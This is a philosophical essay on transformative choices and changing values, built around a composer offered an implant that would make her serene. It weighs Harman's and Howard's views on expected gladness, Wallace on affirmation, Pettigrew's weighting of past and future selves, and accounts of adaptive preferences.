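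Chang holds that commitments create reasons, but that a commitment can settle a choice only when a person's other reasons don't. People therefore can't justify just anything by committing to it. If having a child would make a woman suicidal, for example, she can't make it the rational choice by committing to motherhood.

This restriction makes the proposal hard to apply to the composer. By her values, the two lives aren't on a par, because she would refuse the implant even if it came with a generous pension. The serene woman would be just as sure that the quiet life was better. Someone would have to decide whether to consult the composer's reasons or the serene woman's before either of them could ask whether her other reasons had run out.

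### When there is nothing left to find out

Suppose that the vampires are honest and articulate, and the woman considering their offer can now complete her table.

| | By her human values | By a vampire's values |
|---|---|---|
| Stay human | 7 | 3 |
| Become a vampire | 2 | 9 |

She should refuse according to her human values but accept according to a vampire's. More accurate numbers would help only if they made both columns favor the same choice. Like the composer, she would probably be glad afterward whichever she chose.

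Paul gives a more ordinary example of a woman who loves her life without children and thinks of herself as someone who doesn't want them. All the research and everyone she asks indicate that she would come to think parenthood far better if she had a child. Paul says that if she follows this evidence to maximise her utility, she has to give up her present self and replace it with a future one. Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. She leaves open whether he chose rightly and asks, "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

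Reuter and Messerli think that a change in core preferences causes trouble only when a person bases the decision at least partly on what the outcome would be like, but this seems wrong. A farmer who has children so that they can work his land may stop caring about the land once he has them. He never considered what parenthood would feel like, but whether he should have become a father may still depend on whether we judge by his earlier or later values. They also found that parents and non-parents gave similar ratings to every consideration except cost, but two people can attach the same importance to their life goals and have opposite goals.

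Chang replies that a person can go by her present preferences, once she has taken into account what she expects to prefer later. Learning that she would probably love being a parent may make a woman want a child now, or at least dread the idea less. It may also leave her unmoved, and then, under Chang's rule, she should stay childless. Chang mentions other methods too, such as letting an ideal adviser rank the two sets of preferences. Pettigrew would give weight to the values of past, present and future selves. Chang needs only to show that decision theory has ways of dealing with changing values, and she doesn't argue that any particular one is correct.

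Relying on present values can lead to strange choices. A post on OUPblog describes someone who loves Disney World and is offered a year's pass that becomes valid when she turns 80. By her present values she should pay a high price for it, although she expects to have little interest in Disney World by then. Relying on later values is at least as strange, because the composer would have to accept the implant, along with any other operation that made her rate its results highly enough.

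## Why being glad afterward does not show the choice was right

People often rely on their later values when they make a choice. A woman choosing between a film and an evening's work may decide to work because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks why this reasoning seems sensible here but not when a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to have a child. She answers that being glad of a choice afterward can be entirely reasonable without being a reason to have made it.

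### The missing premise

The short form of the inference goes from "If I do this, I'll be glad I did" to "I should do this." Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy about it. She excludes gladness that would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. A drug might make its user delighted with decisions that ruin him, but nobody thinks this delight is a reason to take the drug.

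Even with those cases excluded, the argument needs a principle that connects a later preference with a present choice. Harman proposes one that she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should already have a preference if she reasonably believes that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse at judging facts and values than she is now.

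1. She predicts that she will be glad she made a certain choice, and that this preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. If she will reasonably prefer something later, when she is no worse a judge than she is now, she should prefer it now.
3. So she should now prefer to make the choice.
4. So she should make it.

Much of Step 2's appeal comes from a similar principle about beliefs. If a woman knows that tomorrow's evidence will make her 90% confident of rain at the weekend, it seems she should be 90% confident today, because her later self is better informed. Philosophers dispute this principle too, but Harman argues that even if it holds for beliefs, it need not hold for preferences. The standard for beliefs is always the truth, which stays the same from one day to the next, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer can change.

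### The deaf child and the young mother

Harman imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to speak. The parents have deaf friends who value their lives and don't wish they had been cured as babies. If the parents decline the operation, Stevie will probably become a happy adult whose character, interests and friendships owe much to his deafness. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone very different. Because they expect to be glad they declined, the parents conclude that they should decline.

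The fourteen-year-old reasons the same way. She knows a baby would make it harder to get an education, and she would be a better mother if she waited. She also knows she would love the child and would never wish she had not conceived him.

Harman thinks both conclusions are wrong. Harman also rejects a possible objection, that love will distort these parents' judgment and they ought to end up wishing for the better alternative. The young mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and had a different child, and still prefer that her son exists. She isn't mistaken about the facts or about which course would have been better.

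According to Harman, once the mother loves her son, it is reasonable for her to prefer the course of events that produced him. At fourteen she has no son to love, so she does not yet have this reason for the preference. Step 2 is therefore false, because she can foresee that she will reasonably have a preference that she should not have now.

If the girl had waited, her son would never have existed, so her choice was at least better for him, whereas Stevie would have existed either way. Harman believes being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing, and concludes that Stevie's parents can reasonably prefer something that was worse in every way they should care about. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, sees too little reason to believe Stevie's life would go better with the cochlear implant. But the parents' inference fails whoever is right. They would come to love Stevie as he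 was whether deafness had made his life much worse, slightly worse or no worse at all, so their gladness can't show which is true.

The composer's case is closer to another of Harman's examples, in which someone considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but he knows the army would make him tough and respectful and that he would come to value both traits. He would become attached to his new character rather than to a new person. Harman thinks this expected gladness is no reason to enlist, though she admits the mistake of treating it as one is harder to see here. The serene woman's gladness has a similar source, since she no longer identifies with the person who wanted to write quartets.

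### Being glad either way

A simpler objection is that the inference can support incompatible choices. Whether the fourteen-year-old conceives now or waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has and be glad of her choice, so the inference supports both. Similarly, the Turnaway Study found that most women came to accept the outcome whether they had an abortion or were denied one.

This objection proves that the inference sometimes fails, but Harman thinks it does not explain why. The girl has strong reasons to wait and can see them, so it would be a mistake to reply that both choices are reasonable if she will be glad either way.

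Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice does not show which choice is better. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and is only just managing. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine him not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with her own good sense. Mary would be gladder of the worse decision, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

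### When the inference works

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a good, though not conclusive, reason to believe one should make it. When she stayed in to work on her paper, working was better for her than seeing a film, which explained both why she should work and why she would be glad she had. In her later paper, she says the inference is good when the considerations that explain the gladness also make the choice right.

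This suggests a test that starts with the reasons the later self would give for being glad and leaves out any she would have only because she had made the choice. The test is whether the remaining reasons, which the present self either accepts already or would accept if she knew the facts, favour the choice. A student deciding whether to revise for an exam can keep "passing matters more to me than the film". The young mother has to leave out "otherwise I wouldn't have my son", and most of what is left favours waiting.

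A later self who differs only in knowing more will pass the test. *Desire Reflection*, a short piece on decision theory, sketches a proof that a person should adopt a later desire now if she knows it will be a rational response to new information. Suppose a patient will learn tomorrow which of two illnesses she has, and gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. She knows she will value an operation at 8 whichever illness it is. Its expected value today is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8, so she can adopt tomorrow's valuation now.

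The calculation works because the patient will judge the operation tomorrow by the values she has today. The composer can't reason this way, because the implant would change her values.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

Parents often tell children who hate their piano lessons that they will be glad of them later. Howard asks whether a child's expected gladness can show that her parents are treating her in a morally permissible way, even if they can't show that the lessons are best for her. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had defended parental authority as a kind of wager that children will later recognise that their parents acted wisely.

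Howard sees why judging a parent's choice by the child's later view is attractive. Hearing parents may not know what it is like to grow up deaf, but they can ask deaf adults how they regard their parents' decisions. But she requires the child to endorse the decision itself, not merely like how it turned out. A father might gamble his son's college fund on slot machines and win four times as much. The son may be happy to have the money and still think his father should not have risked it.

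But Howard argues that even expected endorsement alone can't justify a decision. She retells a supposedly true story by A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family, whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, he would not have been justified in breaking his legs.

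Howard also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who considers using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. The psychiatrist says this is permissible because the patient will be glad afterward, but the only reason he can give for her gladness is that he will have given her the treatment. This explains what would cause her gladness but does not justify the treatment. But Howard thinks Rawls goes too far if he concludes that gladness never counts when the decision caused it. A woman may love music only because her parents made her practise, and still have good reasons of her own for valuing it.

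Howard thinks the mistake is considering only one of the possible futures. She proposes that a decision made for someone is justified if that person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Stevie could reasonably be glad whichever choice his parents made, so they have to decide on other grounds. The clown's father can't tell whether his son would be glad only because he had adjusted to having few options left. If the father leaves his son's legs alone, he has no such reason to distrust his son's later gladness, so the comparison supports that choice.

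Howard and Harman disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Harman accepts expected gladness as evidence for a choice unless there is a reason to discount it, such as an attachment the choice would create. Howard gives it no weight until someone has compared the alternatives. A writer may be glad that she worked on her paper, but she might have been just as glad to have spent the evening with an old friend. Howard's caution seems right for any self-endorsing intervention.

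Her own rule needs similar caution about regret. Suppose the composer would be glad if she accepted the implant, but if she refused it, she would have a terrible winter and wish she had accepted. The implant guarantees that she would be glad, so the case for operating would depend entirely on whether her regret after refusing was reasonable or only a symptom of her sadness.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Harman's examples all concern gladness, so they don't refute this. But she leaves open whether some experiences could make it reasonable to regret even the best choice, much as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice. If they could, foreseeing regret would not always be a reason to choose differently.

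### Affirming the causes of one's life

Being glad of one's present life can involve being glad of whatever produced it. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016), a summary of Wallace's 2013 book, defines all-in regret as a preference, on balance, that something in the past had been otherwise. Someone who has this regret is committed to changing the past if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, so nobody can have both attitudes toward the same thing at the same time. Wallace argues that a young mother who affirms her daughter's existence must also affirm her decision to conceive, because without it there would have been no daughter. He calls this spread of affirmation from a thing to its necessary causes the "affirmation dynamic".

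Affirming something does not always mean affirming what made it possible. A father can admire the firefighter who saved his children without being glad of the fire, since he would much rather there had been no fire and no rescue. Wallace calls this conditional affirmation. He thinks people's affirmation of those they love, and of the projects that give their lives meaning, is usually unconditional.

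Wallace developed his view partly in response to Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin. The painter deserts his family for the South Seas and produces the work that gives his life meaning, so he can't wish that he had stayed. On Wallace's reading, Williams concluded that success had justified the desertion. Wallace denies that being unable to regret a decision ever justifies it. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *The View from Here* for the London Review of Books, gives the example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, which crashes with no survivors. Your friend should still have kept his promise, even though you can't wish that he had.

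Wallace thinks the painter should feel deeply ambivalent, because he wronged people who still have a claim against him. The young mother's position is different because only her daughter could complain of having a mother too young to look after her properly, and the daughter is glad to be alive. Both can still wish they had not faced the choice. He can wish he could have painted without leaving his family, and she can wish she could have had the same child later.

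The dynamic has disturbing results when Wallace applies it to earlier events. A man's ancestors may have met in a refugee camp during a pointless war. If his wife unconditionally affirms his existence, she is committed to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this conclusion and calls it a modest form of nihilism, because our attachments commit us to affirming things that do not deserve to be affirmed.

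Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests a "statute of limitations" on how far back affirmation reaches. Other critics doubt that affirmation has to extend to past events at all. The wife could be glad that her husband exists without taking any view of the war, just as someone can be glad she took an umbrella without having wanted rain. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, admits that he has no argument that this attitude is incoherent, and says only that people don't usually regard those they love this way. This is a large concession, because it leaves open whether love commits anyone to affirming a war.

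On either view, being glad afterward does not show that a past choice was right. If affirming a life does not extend to its causes, being glad of the life implies nothing about the decision that led to it. If it extends to every necessary cause, it includes the war as well as the wedding, so it does not show which causes were good. The serene woman may affirm the operation only because she would not have her present life without it.

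### How much lasting gladness establishes

Gladness that lasts thirty years and survives careful reflection does count in favor of a choice, but its duration adds less than one might expect. In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub says he believes he would have had a better life if his parents had emigrated to France when he was a child. He doesn't regret that they stayed in Romania, because otherwise he would not have met his wife or made his present friends, and would probably not have become a philosopher. He also thinks that people can reasonably be attached to the events that made them who they are, including hardships that did them no good.

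Golub contrasts his case with that of Sonya, whom every doctoral programme in economics has rejected. A few months later she has a dull office job and reasonably wishes that she had got in. After twenty years of friendships and projects that she would not otherwise have had, she may reasonably be glad that she did not get in. By then she has had time to become attached to the life that followed, as people often do after bad choices as well as good ones, so she can be glad even if the rejection did not turn out to be for the best.

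Reflection is more useful, since it can expose passing moods, factual mistakes and the pretence that everything worked out. But it may also lead people to favour the life they actually had. Setiya (*Retrospection*, 2016) argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. A mother knows her son's jokes and the way he laughs at them. She may know that another life would also have contained people worth loving, but she can't fill in the details. The longer she thinks about the two lives, the more vivid her own may seem by comparison.

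Golub replies that he would probably still not regret missing the life in France if he learned everything about it. If he is right, a person with perfect information about both lives could still be glad to have the one she judged worse.

Lasting and reflective gladness, like patients' reports, can refute a prediction of misery, but it is weaker evidence that the choice was better than the alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that such gladness follows 95% of good choices and 80% of bad ones. An observer who began with a probability of 0.5 that a choice was good should raise it only to about 0.54 after learning that the person is glad.

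Golub concludes that people should choose what is best rather than what they expect not to regret. He adds that knowing they will probably come to terms with a bad choice can make a hard decision less agonising.

The reasons behind someone's gladness can be much better evidence than the gladness itself. After thirty years, the serene woman might report that unbroken calm had made her a far more patient friend. The composer already cares about her friends, so she should take this seriously, especially if she had not expected it. But if the serene woman adds that she has never missed the music, the composer should disregard that, because the implant would have made it true however much the music was worth.

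## Weighing values held at different times

The composer's values favour refusing the implant, and the serene woman's favour having it. A person could give weight to both sets of values instead of picking one. She would then have to decide which of her past, present and future values to include, and how to compare the strength of a wish she has at thirty with that of one she will have at sixty.

### Values a person has lost

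In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he later asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that the middle-aged landowner cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man.

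Parfit also described how, when he was young, he wanted to be a poet. He wanted to write poems even if he later lost the desire, which he did. Hardly anyone would tell the older Parfit to write poems for the younger one's sake. This is awkward for people who think prudence gives equal weight to a person's desires whenever she has them, because they would have to count the desires she has lost.

The Russian's case is weaker evidence for counting past desires than it first appears. The peasants stand to gain the land and his wife has given her word, so she may have good reasons to refuse him even if his youthful values do not affect what is good for him now.

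In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that past values sometimes count. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and committed herself to physics, and now a band and a university have both made her an offer. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother set aside her painting and country walks to educate her. The grandmother has died, but Roshni may reasonably let her grandmother's hopes tip the balance towards going to university. Blandine has likewise benefited from her younger selves' sacrifices, and Pettigrew thinks she owes their values some weight.

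A critic could object that the grandmother died still wanting Roshni to study, whereas Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that Blandine is a group of selves, each of which kept its values until it ceased to exist. Anyone who thinks Blandine is one person who changed her mind can reject this reply. If Pettigrew is right, though, the composer has an extra reason to refuse the implant, since her past selves practised for years so that she could write music.

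Some apparent changes of value are only temptation. Parfit and James Griffin discussed a lifelong atheist who feels drawn to call a priest on his deathbed. They thought he should not call one, because his past values still count. Pettigrew suspects that the man is an atheist to the end and that terror is interfering with his choice, so his present values are already reason enough not to call. He contrasts this man with an atheist tourist who is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* shortly before a fatal accident. She may call a priest, because her values really have changed.

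### When a satisfied desire does someone good

Desire theorists disagree about the time at which a satisfied desire benefits someone. The answer is obvious if she gets what she wants while she wants it. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo 2025) compares six views about cases in which she wants something at one time and it happens at another.

| View | Desire about the future, lost before it comes true | Desire about the past, formed after the event |
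|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | Benefit when she had the desire | Benefit when she has the desire |
| Time of object | Benefit when it comes true | Benefit when the event happened |
| Later time | Benefit when it comes true | Benefit when she has the desire |
| Fusion | Benefit at the two times taken together | Benefit at the two times taken together |
| Concurrentism | No benefit | No benefit |
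| Choo's view | No benefit | Benefit when she has the desire |

Choo defends his view with two cases. At 21, Gary wants to live in Japan. He loses all interest by his late twenties, but at thirty he has to move there for his job. Living there does not seem to benefit him. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty, she takes up singing seriously and wishes she had sung well at university. Choo thinks that if she did sing well then, this is good for her at fifty, even if she never finds out.

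Choo's view has an awkward result in the composer's case. She wants to be writing music in ten years, but if she has the implant she will have lost that desire by then. If satisfying such a desire can't benefit her, presumably frustrating it can't harm her either, so she loses her main reason for refusing. The serene woman's wish that the operation had taken place is a satisfied desire about the past, so it does benefit her. A surgeon could therefore do a patient some good just by making her want what he had already done to her. Concurrentism, which Heathwood has defended, avoids this by counting neither desire.

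Gary's case may also be a poor guide to the composer's. Some philosophers think he wanted to live in Japan only if he still wanted to when the time came, which would explain why the posting does him no good. The composer's wish has no such condition, since losing the wish is part of what she objects to.

Brandt doubted that desire theorists could explain what they wanted to maximise. He imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Over the next 44 years the boy's desire for the ride may grow, vanish and turn into dread. Anyone who wants to maximise the satisfaction of his desires has to choose an age at which to measure this one, or a way of averaging it over the years, and Brandt saw no principled way to choose. He thought it made more sense to aim at happiness.

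### Counting only the present

On a simpler approach, only a person's present desires give her reasons to act. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) imagines a young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope and doesn't care that he might spend his life in a wheelchair. On this approach, he has no reason to be careful unless he already wants something that an accident would take from him. Sobel rejects this result because he holds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help make that happen.

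Sobel supports his principle by pointing out that the present and the future self are the same person. Shemmer replies that this doesn't settle which of the person's reasons apply today. A man's birthday ten years from now is also his own, but he has no reason to celebrate it this year. Shemmer also imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. He doubts that he must start working now for the success of a life he finds unattractive.

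Shemmer thinks future reasons sometimes matter now, because people are often wrong about what they currently care about. The hiker may be more attached to his legs than he realises, so he would do well to adopt a policy of taking his future seriously. The same argument gives the composer a reason to check whether she has overrated music or underrated calm, but no reason to adopt the serene woman's values if she hasn't.

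### Judging each life by the person who leads it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist gives future attitudes a much larger role. He argues that a prudent person should consider how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she isn't leading. Take again the man who will wish for the other life whether or not he marries. Suppose that as a husband he would score marriage 4 and single life 6, and that as a bachelor he would score marriage 5 and single life −3. Under Bykvist's rule, only the 4 and the −3 count, so the man should marry.

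Bykvist warns elsewhere that we risk incoherence if desires determine what is good for people and preferences determine what is better for them. The same numbers illustrate this problem. The married man likes his marriage, so it is good for him, and as a single man he would dislike being single, so that life would be bad for him. Yet as a married man he prefers single life, so judged by his preferences, the bad life is better for him than the good one.

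Like Hare's restriction, Bykvist's rule ignores the serene woman's gladness about the operation but fully counts how much she likes her quiet life. If she likes that life more than the composer would like her own life after refusing the implant, the rule recommends the implant, no matter how strongly the composer objects now.

### A weighted sum

Pettigrew gives weight both to the self who is choosing and to the selves who will live with the result. He became interested in the problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* he describes himself as a kind of corporate entity made up of selves with different values. He thinks a person should choose the option with the highest value on this formula:

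V(option) = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome given option) × [w₁U₁(outcome) + w₂U₂(outcome) + …].

Here U₁, U₂, … are the utilities that the person's selves at different times assign to the outcome, and w₁, w₂, … are weights that add up to one. The probabilities are the present self's. Pettigrew sees no need to average beliefs, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true and the present self can already take account of their evidence. The selves share no such aim for their values, so a self would have a complaint if the person left out its values.

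The scores for an outcome come only from selves who exist in it. To apply the formula to the composer, suppose that the results of each choice are certain and that only her present self and one later self matter.

| | Present self | Later self who lives with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the implant | 10 | 7 |
| Accept the implant | 2 | 9 |

Let a be the weight on her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − a. Refusing is then worth 10a + 7(1 − a), or 7 + 3a, and accepting is worth 2a + 9(1 − a), or 9 − 7a. The two are equal when a is 0.2. She should refuse if a is higher, which seems a modest requirement.

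It is less modest if there are many later selves. Suppose the composer expects to live another thirty years, counts one later self for each year, and gives each the same weight as her present self. Her present self then has a weight of 1/31, or about 0.03, and the formula recommends the implant. Pettigrew rejects equal weights. He thinks they would make a person feel alienated from her decisions, since she would have to serve distant selves she doesn't recognise as herself.

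The result also depends on how contented the surgeons can make her. If a stronger implant raised the serene woman's score from 9 to 20, accepting would be worth 20 − 18a, and the two options would tie at a weight of about 0.62. A composer who gave her present self half the weight should refuse the original implant but accept the stronger one, although she objects to both equally. Even at a weight of 0.9, she should accept an implant that produced a score above 79. Unless something limits how high the later score can go, a strong enough implant can make accepting the better option at any weight below one.

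Pettigrew has also applied his method to nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Cass Sunstein and Paul had pointed out that a nudge into a life-changing experience can be self-endorsing, because the experience can change the person's values so that she approves of the nudge afterward. Pettigrew responds by weighing her values from different times instead of relying on her later approval. This is an improvement, since her earlier values now count. But the weighted sum includes her later values even if the nudge produced them, so the nudge can still raise its own score.

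### Whether two selves use the same scale

These calculations assume that a 9 from the serene woman means as much as a 9 from the composer. Decision theorists usually measure utility by the risks a person would take. Suppose the composer gives 10 to keeping her music, the best outcome she can think of, and 0 to the worst. She gives the implant a 2 if she finds it as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. The serene woman can score her options in the same way, but no one can tell from her choices between gambles whether she wants a quiet afternoon as much as the composer wants to finish a quartet.

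The composer also cannot choose the serene woman's zero point arbitrarily. If two friends each score every film they might see, adding 3 to all of one friend's scores does not change how the films rank, because every film gains equally. But the serene woman exists only if the composer accepts the implant, so adding 3 to her scores raises only that option. Her score goes from 9 to 12, which moves the tie from 0.2 to about 0.38.

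Some economists solve the problem by giving each person's worst option a 0 and best option a 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) applies this method to the selves of a person whose preferences change over time. If both the composer and the serene woman rank both options, the composer gives 1 to refusing and 0 to the implant, and the serene woman does the reverse. The tie is then always at 0.5, however contented the implant makes her. But the composer's passion for music counts no more than a slight preference for quiet would. The method also counts the serene woman's view of a composing life she would not be leading, and Bykvist thinks that view is irrelevant.

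Including more options in the scale makes it partly reflect strength of feeling, but causes another problem. Pettigrew imagines Kimmy, who keeps thinking of more wonderful lives. Each new best life scores 1 and lowers her scores for everything else, even though her actual life is no worse. The reverse effect would help the surgeons, because if the implant stopped the serene woman from imagining anything better than a quiet afternoon, her afternoons would score 1.

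Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. A woman who becomes a police officer might judge that her liking for the job has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer one kind of working day to another. Two suitable judgments of this kind are enough to put both selves' scores on one scale. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make these judgments, but the composer may be unable to. Before the operation she can only guess how much the serene woman will like quiet, and afterward the serene woman has to remember how strongly she once wished for something she no longer wants.

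### Whether the first self can speak for the rest

Economists often assume that a planner's utility at the start of her life measures her welfare over the whole of it if she is consistent, meaning that her later selves always agree with her earlier plans for the time that remains. Peitler and Schlag argue that this assumption conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, under which one option is better than another if at least one self prefers it and every other self finds it at least as good.

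Suppose a woman values tomorrow's consumption at 90% of today's. One plan gives her 10 units today and 10 tomorrow, and another gives her 1 today and 20 tomorrow. Today she is indifferent, since 10 + 9 and 1 + 18 both equal 19. Tomorrow, if she no longer cares what she consumed the day before, she will prefer the plan that gives her 20. Her later selves are indifferent. By the Pareto principle, the second plan is better for her overall, even though she values the two plans equally today.

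Peitler and Schlag thus have a good argument for giving later selves some weight, provided that people are indifferent to their past consumption, which Peitler and Schlag leave as an open question. The argument doesn't show how much weight later selves should get. Giving tomorrow's self a weight of 0.001 would be enough to break the tie. A composer who gave the serene woman that weight would still refuse the implant, and this would not violate the Pareto principle, because the two selves disagree. It is also unclear whether the principle applies to the serene woman, since she will exist only if the composer accepts the implant, whereas tomorrow's consumer will exist whichever plan today's consumer follows.

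### Weighting selves by connectedness

Parfit suggested that people may reasonably care less about future selves to whom they are less closely connected by links such as shared memories, beliefs and traits of character. This would help explain why the young Russian regards the landowner he may become almost as another man. Pettigrew defends using connectedness to set the weights, and also allows a self to count for more if it shares the present self's values.

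The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that such weights make people easy to exploit. Most of a person's memories of this minute will fade within an hour, so she is much less connected to herself an hour from now than a minute from now. A year from now, the same 59 minutes make almost no difference to that connection. So she may be willing to wait the extra time for a larger treat next year, then change her mind when the day comes. Someone could charge her for both decisions. Pettigrew compares this to paying in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* instead of *In the Heights*, then paying again in the afternoon to switch back, when the *In the Heights* ticket was free all along.

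Pettigrew accepts that people who weight their selves this way can lose money, but denies that this makes them irrational. Anyone whose preferences change, for whatever reason, can be made to lose money in the same way, and it would be odd to call every change of preference irrational. The only principled way he sees to keep the weights fixed is to make them equal, which brings back the problem of alienation. His reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that connectedness is the right basis for the weights.

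The composer's case depends heavily on which connections count. Her memories, intelligence and friendships survive the operation, so by those measures she is closely connected to the serene woman. If shared values matter most, she is much closer to the later self who refused. Suppose that self gets a weight of 0.5 and the serene woman 0.2. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, and accepting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. The surgeons would have to raise the serene woman's score above 34.5 to reverse the result.

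These weights make it harder to justify an intervention by the contentment it engineers, but they do so by favouring whatever values the person already has. A bigot who expects living abroad to cure him of his prejudices could give his tolerant later self a low weight for the same reason, and stay at home.

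## When the history of a value discredits it

Weighting selves by connectedness favours whatever values a person already has. Many philosophers look instead at how she acquired the new ones. On their view, the serene woman's gladness counts only if she acquired the values behind it in the right way. Her gladness would count for more if she had lost interest in music through years of thought than if surgeons had removed it.

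### Four tests

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. By their measure, keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't reduce his welfare, since he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them. Elster discredits an adaptive preference like this one if an unconscious drive adjusted it to the available options. He has no such objection to what he calls character planning, in which someone who knows her options are limited deliberately trains herself to want what she can get.

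The philosopher John Christman asks how the person would react if she watched her desire develop. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, counts a desire as her own if it meets three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. In paraphrase, they are:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
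2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality asks only that her beliefs not obviously contradict one another and that her preferences not run in a circle.

Alfred Mele's test in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) depends on how a person acquired a value. According to *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009), a value is not authentically hers if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and if the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing her values rationally and revising them. Mele makes two exceptions. Bypassing does not discredit a value if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has, or once had, other values that would support her identifying with the new one. Those supporting values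 don't count if they are themselves unsheddable and she acquired them through bypassing she didn't arrange.

According to Petersen (2008), *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, Wayne Sumner counts a person's happiness as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed if no further information would change how she evaluates her life. A businessman who is happy because he doesn't know that his wife and partner are cheating him may fail this requirement. Happiness is autonomous if the standards behind it did not come from sources such as indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner has in mind people like the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". He doesn't say which theory of autonomy is correct, so his test has to be supplemented with one of the others.

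Petersen objects that misery can also rest on a mistake. If a stranger points a gun at someone and counts to ten, the victim suffers terribly even if the gun is a toy. On Petersen's reading, Sumner has to deny that the victim was badly off at the time. This is a good objection to the information requirement, but it hardly affects the case of the serene woman, who knows exactly what the surgeons did. The pill in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* replaces a man's attachments and leaves him more satisfied while all his beliefs about his life remain accurate, so only the autonomy requirement could discredit his satisfaction.

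### What it means to act behind someone's back

Colburn (2011) complains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never draws a clear line between adaptation and character planning. People seldom plan to become hungry or sleepy, yet wanting to eat or sleep isn't suspect, so a preference can't be suspect just because it formed unconsciously. Elster also suggests that a drive shapes adaptive preferences, whereas people plan their characters according to their preferences about what to prefer. But preferences about what to prefer can be suspect too. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing has made her want to have only obedient desires, and who therefore suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes.

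Colburn proposes that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it could explain the preference only if it stayed hidden from the person. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some and thinking this is because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find a reason of their own for wanting ice cream or treat the desire as an alien craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour while admitting that he thinks so because they are out of reach.

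This account better explains what is wrong in the fox's case, but it doesn't explain what is wrong in the composer's. If the surgeons operate against her will and tell her so, the influence isn't covert. Afterward, the serene woman can say that she lost interest in music because of the implant and remain as uninterested as ever. Colburn can agree that something else is wrong with the operation, because he treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for an independent preference but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

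### Whether adaptation is a fault

Donald Bruckner, who defended adaptive preferences in 2009, thinks many of them are rational and worth pursuing. Suppose a man wants to be a pilot, learns that his eyesight is too poor, and comes to love teaching instead. He can do this without telling himself that flying is dull, so Bruckner distinguishes his change of taste from the fox's false belief that the grapes are sour. Bruckner would let the man judge for himself whether the new preference is a good one. If he endorses it after thinking about it, it doesn't matter that he would never have discovered it with better eyesight.

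That seems right for the teacher, and for many people who find new interests after an injury. But Bruckner admits he hasn't settled what sort of reflection should count. The serene woman can still endorse her indifference to music however long she reflects, so we can't judge from her endorsement whether to trust it.

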